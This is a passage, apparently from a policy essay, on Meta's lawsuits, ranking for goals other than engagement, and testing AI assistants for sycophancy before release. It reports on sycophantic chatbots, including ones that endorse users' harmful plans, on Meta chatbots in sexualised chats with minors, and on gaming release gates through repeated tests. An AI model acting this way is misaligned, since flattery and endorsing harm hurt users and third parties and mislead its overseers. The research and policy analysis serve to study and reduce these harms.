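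The evidence on mental health was more open to dispute. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. He adjusted for the other influences recorded in his survey data, but unhappy teenagers may also turn to social media more, and a survey taken at one time can't fully separate that effect from harm caused by social media. The judge acknowledged that many things affect mental health, that Meta's services have benefits, and that more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than Instagram.

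He also found that Meta's published prevalence figures did not adequately disclose the risks to young people. One expert, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that the figures measure Meta's compliance with its own ability to detect problems. This criticism fits the proactive rate better than prevalence. But prevalence is an average over all users, so a teenager's parents could not learn much from it about the risks to their child.

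The two-sentence finding on chatbots states that harmful engagement extends to sexualised interactions with Meta's chatbots. It cites Brian Levine, an expert on child exploitation, who described how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots. It does not address who made which decision in 2024, so it neither confirms nor refutes the filing's claims about Zuckerberg.

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss a sexualised interaction with a child, KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports. Meta is appealing. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the decree also bans overnight notifications for minors and requires Meta to hide like counts by default and report publicly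 on its compliance twice a year.

The Oakland trial ended in a settlement after eight days, so it produced no finding on the states' accusations. *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that users under 18 will by default have a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 am, and that only their parents will be able to lift these limits. Meta must also offer these users a feed without the algorithms that encourage endless scrolling. These terms reverse its old policy of leaving teenagers to find and turn on the safety tools.

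Meta will also remove cosmetic surgery filters from Instagram under a legal settlement. Massachusetts alleged in 2023 that Zuckerberg vetoed a ban on these filters in 2020, citing demand for them and a lack of data showing harm. If the allegation is true, Meta's own staff proposed the change years before the settlement required it.

The sums look smaller next to Meta's profit, which was about $60 billion in 2025. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) suggests this comparison. The $942 million from the first New Mexico case is less than six days of that profit. The Oakland settlement spreads about $12 billion over ten years, or about 2% of that profit each year. Meta owes the other $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap adopt similar protections and match its payment. The judge doubted that they would, according to the Daily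 Journal.

The second New Mexico case could cost far more. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that jurors counted 43,899,720 violations, which would have come to $219 billion at the maximum penalty. The judge reduced this to $25 billion, about five months of profit. The false statements concerned subjects such as data privacy, hate speech and misinformation. A company that overstates how well it moderates an assistant might therefore face a similar claim, although the jury did not consider one.

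### What the laws require

Large penalties give companies a reason to prevent harm, but they also discourage companies from looking for it. One of the Instagram employees in the 2023 chat thought the lawyers were trying "to avoid more facebook files", meaning another leak like Haugen's. If a company studies whether its AI characters make people dependent, the research may become evidence in the next trial, whereas without it the company can claim it didn't know.

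The European Union's Digital Services Act partly removes that advantage by making the study compulsory. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including risks from recommenders and risks to minors. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must have compliance officers who are independent of the product teams and report directly to management. The officers have no veto, but product managers can't easily stop them from raising objections with management. An AI character inside Instagram looks like a feature that should trigger an assessment.

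NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of new features for privacy and other risks. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions, and that people would still review new and complex ones. This depends on Meta sorting the cases correctly, and it could easily mistake a small change to an assistant's tone for a low-risk one.

American laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate the conversation itself. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's, which took effect in January 2026, has similar rules. It also requires a reminder to take a break every three hours for users the company knows to be minors, and it lets people who have been harmed sue. An earlier draft of the California law would also have restricted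 unpredictable rewards that keep people using a companion, but legislators removed that part, so the law barely restricts what a company trains its chatbot to optimize for.

New Mexico may go further. The court left strict age verification to the state's legislature. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Torrez was helping to draft two bills on consumer protection and child safety that would cover AI and chatbots as well as social media. California lawmakers were considering a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

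### Does control over the model give safety staff more power?

Facebook's integrity staff could only demote or remove what other people wrote, whereas staff who train an assistant can change what it writes. They can also produce evidence faster. If an assistant fails 600 of 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm, and only 300 after retraining, its failure rate has dropped by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four, before any user has seen the new version. A team trying to reduce blackmail on a feed might need 16 million people in each group of an experiment to show a benefit. Safety staff should therefore find it much easier to win the typical dispute when the harm is visible in a single conversation. They have little advantage when the harm is dependence or a slow loss of friendships, because tests with simulated users can't measure how months of use affect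 a real person.

Technical control is also less secure than it seems. Managers decide how much weight safety gets against the rewards for pleasing users. Each new round of training can weaken behaviour learned in the last one, and a change to the system prompt can undo some of the work within hours, as happened with Grok.

Some decisions concern access to the model rather than its behavior, such as whether 14-year-olds may use it and whether parents can switch it off. The objection to underage romantic characters did concern its behavior, and engineers could have trained the model to refuse those roles in 2024, but someone first had to decide that it should.

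Safety staff gain more from a rule that the company sets before it sees test results. OpenAI's expert testers had only their unease about the flattering GPT-4o update, and good A/B results outweighed it. At Slingshot, an automated check for sycophancy blocked a draft prompt with acceptable retention, without anyone having to win an argument. A platform could likewise set a limit on the failure rates of its AI characters and record the name of any executive who waives it. In the New Mexico filing, the only record of who refused parental controls is one employee telling another that it was a "Mark decision".

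## Alternatives to engagement as the target

Platforms have tried ranking their feeds for better targets than engagement, but have published little of what they learned. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected some of it at a one-day workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. They added evidence from leaked documents and published studies where they could, but some claims still rely on statements from unnamed companies.

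Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a measure:

- company goals, such as the number of daily users
- team goals for the next six to twelve months, which the company checks against a group of users who did not get the new features
- launch decisions, usually after a test of one or two weeks
- the value model itself.

A measure adopted at one level may have little effect if decisions at another level work against it. For example, if engineers add predicted satisfaction to the value model but managers approve launches based on time spent, the engineers can give satisfaction only as much weight as they can without reducing time spent.

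### Asking users about single posts

Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts. Facebook, for example, asks whether a post was worth the user's time. The company trains a model on the answers, predicts how everyone else would answer, and adds the prediction to the value model:

score = engagement terms + w × P(the user would call this post worth their time)

Survey answers are very scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The system shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users click an answer on fewer than 2% of those, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer. To keep clicks and watch time from outweighing the answers, the engineers gave the survey its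 own small set of parameters, then trained the main ranker to favor the kinds of video that users had called satisfying.

In seven-day A/B tests in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time also rose by about half a percent, so there was no short-term trade-off with engagement. But Kuaishou asks its question while the video is still playing, so the answer may come from the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model. Asking the next morning about the previous evening's hour of videos would be more likely to detect regret.

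One workshop participant's platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters a lot. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Creators can't easily manipulate survey results, because the platform picks at random who gets a question. The company's own employees are best placed to do it, since they can try different wordings until one supports the change they already want. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its question about whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers tracked misinformation. That was arguably a good cause, but employees could use the same method to justify a harmful change.

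Partnership on AI suggested paying a panel of users to answer questions daily. This would produce more data and show how the same people's opinions change as the ranker adjusts to them.

An assistant could ask for a rating after the user has had time to act on its advice. For example, two weeks after a conversation about a quarrel with a sister, the app could ask whether the advice helped. If about half of people say yes, detecting a difference of five percentage points between two versions of the assistant takes 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², or 1,600 answers per version. At a 5% response rate, the company would have to ask 32,000 people about each version, which is easy for a large platform.

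The people who give delayed ratings won't be typical, and someone who stopped speaking to her sister on an assistant's advice may defend that advice rather than admit a mistake. Even so, a delayed rating reflects more experience than an instant reaction. The hearts that Han and colleagues trained on were only modestly linked to retention. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on a person's first day went with 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI 14 days later, which is the difference between a 50% chance and about a 52% chance. That link also doesn't show whether the answers were any good.

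### Scoring quality

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. Google pays raters to judge search results, YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist, and Facebook has checked how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook. The ranker then raises or lowers posts according to the score.

Ranking for quality usually lowers engagement at first. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a group without the change. Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment by removing many quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, most importantly the terms against clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active.

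A company that relied on tests of two or three weeks would have rejected YouTube's change and scrapped Facebook's protections. Presumably it takes people a while to notice that a feed has become less worth opening. Workshop participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score raise long-term retention, but these two cases are the main public evidence. Both concern content that disappoints the people who click on it, whereas hostile political posts may not drive anyone away.

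Language models make it cheaper to score subtler qualities. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) proposes turning scales that social scientists have already tested, such as one measuring support for partisan violence, into instructions for a language model that rates posts. The scores would still contain mistakes. When Ghasemian and colleagues used a language model to label conspiratorial or extreme YouTube videos, it found 88% of those that human reviewers had identified, but 38% of the videos it flagged were false alarms. Those errors may be tolerable if the platform only moves flagged videos down the list. Publishers can also learn to imitate whatever the score rewards, for instance by buying outside traffic.

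### Release gates for assistants

A test that ignores whether the user liked a reply, such as a count of sycophantic answers, is an assistant's nearest equivalent to a quality score. The company can include it in a formula or use it as a gate, a limit that no other result can outweigh. Suppose draft A raises retention by 2% but 14% of its messages are sycophantic, while draft B raises retention by 1% with 3% sycophantic. If the formula subtracts 0.05 for each percentage point of sycophancy, A wins:

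A: 2 − 0.05 × 14 = 1.30

B: 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.85

A gate at 5% rejects A however many people come back. Slingshot's gate stopped a similar draft for Ash.

Developers can get a failing version past a gate by chance if they try enough times. A version that is sycophantic 6% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of passing a 5% limit in a test of 500 conversations. If developers test five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A company can prevent this by using larger tests, using fresh conversations each time, and requiring the top of the margin of error, not just the estimate, to fall below the limit.

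### Keeping some people on the old version

YouTube and Facebook discovered the delayed effects of quality scores only because they kept control groups long enough. Twitter kept a group on a chronological feed from 2016, and by 2022 researchers reported that its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Ten days into a 2018 test of a partly chronological feed, Facebook found that time spent had fallen 3%, and it was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiment, time spent fell by an average of 20% over three months.

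A control group can also correct a misleading survey. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. But in a test that kept some users on the old ranking, the new one increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Something other than the new ranking may have been making people unhappier that year, although later results on satisfaction were barely significant or not significant.

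With a long-running control group, engineers have to maintain the old version, and its users miss out on real improvements. Comparing the two groups also misses effects that reach both, such as publishers turning to outrage. And the company will see slow effects only on what it measures, so if it measures retention, it will get a better estimate of retention.

Measuring wellbeing instead of engagement is difficult. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as wellbeing or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing between those with the 2018 ranking and those without it. When Instagram hid like counts, people reported 2% less negative comparison with others, but their wellbeing did not change. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". For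 example, reducing unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers is easier than making teenagers happier.

Assistants may be easier to test in this respect. The three-week study of sycophantic and neutral chatbots found a gap of 0.20 SD in satisfaction with social life. To detect a gap that large, a company needs 16 ÷ 0.20², or 400 respondents per group. Two versions of a real assistant would normally differ much less than those chatbots did, but detecting even a 0.05 SD gap takes only 6,400 respondents per group.

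### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like post A, while 50% and 45% like post B. If the two groups are the same size, A has the higher average approval, 50% to 47.5%. A bridging score might multiply the two shares instead:

A: 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09

B: 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225

X uses a related method to decide which Community Notes, the corrections users add to posts, to show. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than comments with reactions from one side.

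*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of alternative feed rankings. For six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with a browser extension that kept the platforms' own rankings for a control group and gave everyone else one of five alternatives. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X.

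Stray and colleagues conclude that reducing polarisation need not conflict with a platform's business. The rankers did little harm to the business, but their benefits were also small. Users reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 SD) and no change in wellbeing. The results for individual rankers also support bridging less than the overall figure suggests. The ranker closest to the idea replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. It did not significantly reduce polarisation, and it cut time spent on X. A ranker that placed posts showing qualities such as compassion or curiosity higher had no clear effect either, until the researchers also ranked insulting and outraged posts lower. The other ranker with a clear effect added news from reliable outlets.

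The extension worked only on computers, and it could not change what anyone posted. If a platform adopted bridging for everybody, politicians would have a reason to write for both sides, which might increase the benefit, but campaigners would also have a reason to run accounts that pretend to belong to the other side. Bridging could also rank a well-documented accusation against one party below a bland post that nobody minds.

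An assistant has no audience whose approval it can count, so *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates one. When a user describes a conflict, a frozen copy of the model names up to three other people with a stake in it. The model being trained writes ten varied replies, and the frozen copy judges whether the user and each of these people would accept or veto each reply. The model then learns to prefer replies that everyone would accept over replies that anyone would veto.

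Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how the training changed four kinds of sycophancy. The first row is an average over four small models.

| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model's and people's rates of endorsing the user, on ordinary advice questions | 17.8% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Endorses a stated plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Sides with a user whom Reddit judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
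| Clears both parties when each tells the same story | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

The last test is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on Reddit being right. However, the trained model more often blamed users whom Reddit had cleared, so some of the improvement came from being harsher. The imagined stakeholders may also reflect the model's stereotypes. All the models were small, whereas in tests by Isley and colleagues, several leading 2026 models already gave much the same verdict whoever told the story. No real users took part, so nobody knows how this training would affect retention.

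The researchers also tried training a model to stay neutral. When a user wrote that he didn't love his girlfriend and had cheated on her, this model replied that his feelings were valid and that the episode did not define his worth. The reply took no position on the cheating, but he could easily have read it as approval.

### Controls in the user's own words

Feed controls let users state what they want, but very few people use them. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, compared with 35% who left the counts hidden when that was the default. The default therefore had far more effect on whether counts were hidden than people's preferences did.

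The few people who use controls still provide useful information. Facebook users pressed negative buttons, such as the X that hides a post, about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook trained a model on these signals and used it in ranking, the share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. This supports Shirali's theoretical result that a rare but deliberate signal can be very valuable. However, some users report or hide posts to hurt rivals, so platforms limit how much one person's signals can affect what others see.

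Written instructions are more expressive than buttons, but people forget about them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that lets people make requests, such as more scientific fun facts and fewer video games. As they scroll, the extension occasionally asks whether a video fits their request, and it suggests new requests based on what they watch. It then adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's ranker.

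Barua and colleagues spent ten days comparing a version of the system that prompted users with one that waited for them to take the initiative. People who received prompts refined their requests 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who didn't. Videos they wanted to see made up 49% of the feeds in the prompted group and 20% in the other. With only 15 participants, the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference in how often people revised their requests is large enough to take seriously.

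Users can also give an assistant written instructions, including a request to challenge them. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added "Be critical" to messages that announced a harmful plan, the share of replies that took an explicit position rose from 16% to 51%. Training raised it to 86%. The instruction helped, though less than training did, and the users who most need it may be the least likely to type it.

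### Warning labels

Some legislators hope that users will resist flattery if the app warns them about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict, over eight turns, with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take their side. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation, with one of three messages:

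- The chatbot is an AI and not a human.
- It is an AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong.
- It may do that, and research has shown that this harms relationships and wellbeing.

The first label, which resembles the reminders that some state laws require, had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The other two made people trust the chatbot less, rate it as less objective and feel less inclined to return, by 0.11 to 0.18 SD. But people felt just as understood by it, and neither label significantly changed how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

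The title slightly overstates the results. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 SD as the smallest effect that would matter. For the strongest label, the 95% interval rules out an increase that large in willingness to repair. It does not rule out a reduction that large in people's belief that they were right, which could have fallen by as much as 0.20 SD. Even so, a company would be unwise to rely on a label. It could lose some return visits while leaving most of the harm in place, and it might treat the label as a reason not to fix the model.

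### What companies claim and what outsiders can check

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes the clearest public commitment to a target other than engagement. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It had begun to suggest breaks during long sessions and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It also acknowledged that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

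Return visits are still a form of engagement. The statement also leaves out which measure decides a launch or supplies the training reward, so the company's A/B tests might not reflect it even if its goals do. OpenAI argued that its interests match its users' because people who get real help will subscribe. It has since started showing ads to Americans who use the free version, so the argument now applies to fewer people.

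Meta describes Facebook's goal as showing people posts that they "find valuable". Outsiders could partly check this when Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts in 2021 and 2022. By the Integrity Institute's count, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 60–80% of those posts failed basic quality checks, for example because an anonymous account had copied them from elsewhere. The lists show which posts the ranker spread most widely, though 20 posts can't represent billions of personal feeds. Investors have heard about time spent and retention for Meta's assistants. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which show its instructions but not the rewards it was trained on.

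Platforms could also reconsider the targets they set for staff. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, platforms often tie performance reviews to engagement. An engineer whose bonus depends on the number of user sessions will probably pay more attention to that number than to the company's mission statement.

Outsiders can observe much of a feed without the platform's permission. The browser extension that Stray and colleagues used recorded 196 million items on participants' screens and 84 million likes, shares and other actions. A similar tool could collect volunteers' chats with AI assistants, but it would miss chats in mobile apps. People with the most troubling conversations may also be the least willing to share them.

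A proper audit of an assistant would need a random sample of conversations, handled under strict privacy rules, along with the training rewards and the records of launch decisions. The most telling record would show the company rejecting a version even though people used it more. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update comes close, but it followed the launch and a public outcry.

### A plan for one release

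*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a four-week test in late 2025 on the Japanese job site Wantedly Visit. The researchers compared recommendations designed to keep job seekers on the site with recommendations designed to produce the most matches. Their main measure was whether active users stopped visiting, and they also checked that employers did not leave. Like these recommendations, an assistant's advice affects people other than the user, and those people never appear in the assistant's usage data.

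| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Gate before the test | Limits on sycophancy, dangerous replies and false refusals, measured on fresh conversations |
| Primary measure | Share of people who say two weeks later that an answer helped |
| Must not worsen | Satisfaction with social life, emotional dependence, and fairness to the other person in a conflict |
| Length | 12 weeks, with 1% of users staying on the old version for a year |
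| Groups to examine separately | The heaviest users, people seeking emotional support, and teenagers if they have access |
| Stopping rule | Stop early for harm, never for success |

If 60% of people say the old version helped, detecting a rise of two percentage points takes 16 × 0.24 ÷ 0.02², or 9,600 answers per group. At a 5% response rate, the company has to ask 192,000 people in each group. It also records retention and time spent, but neither can justify a launch.

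Satisfaction with social life is one of the measures that must not worsen, so the company should launch only if the 95% interval rules out a fall of more than 0.05 SD, a quarter of the effect in the three-week study. Finding no significant decline in these measures isn't enough, because a small test could miss a real one. Ruling out a fall of that size takes about 6,400 answers per group. The company can't survey the sister in the quarrel, so it tests fairness to her by giving the assistant the same story told from each side.

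YouTube's watch time took about twelve weeks to recover, and Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users need roughly three months to adjust to a new ranking. The purpose of keeping a group on the old version for a year is to detect slower changes.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Among 6,400 randomly chosen people, the heaviest 5% of users number 320, a sample that can reveal only effects of about 0.22 SD or more. The company should therefore survey 1,600 heavy users per group, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. It has to choose them by their use before the test, because the new version may change who becomes a heavy user.

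Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the company checks one measure every week for 12 weeks and stops the test whenever a decline is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a harmless version has about a one-in-five chance of failing at some point. Using a 0.4% level at each check keeps that chance below 5%. A confirmed case in which the assistant encouraged suicide should stop the test at once, regardless of the statistical results.

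Suppose 62% of people say the new version helped, up from 60%, and retention has risen by 3%. But among the heaviest users, satisfaction with social life has fallen by 0.12 SD, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.19. Under this plan, the company keeps the old version and works out what went wrong.
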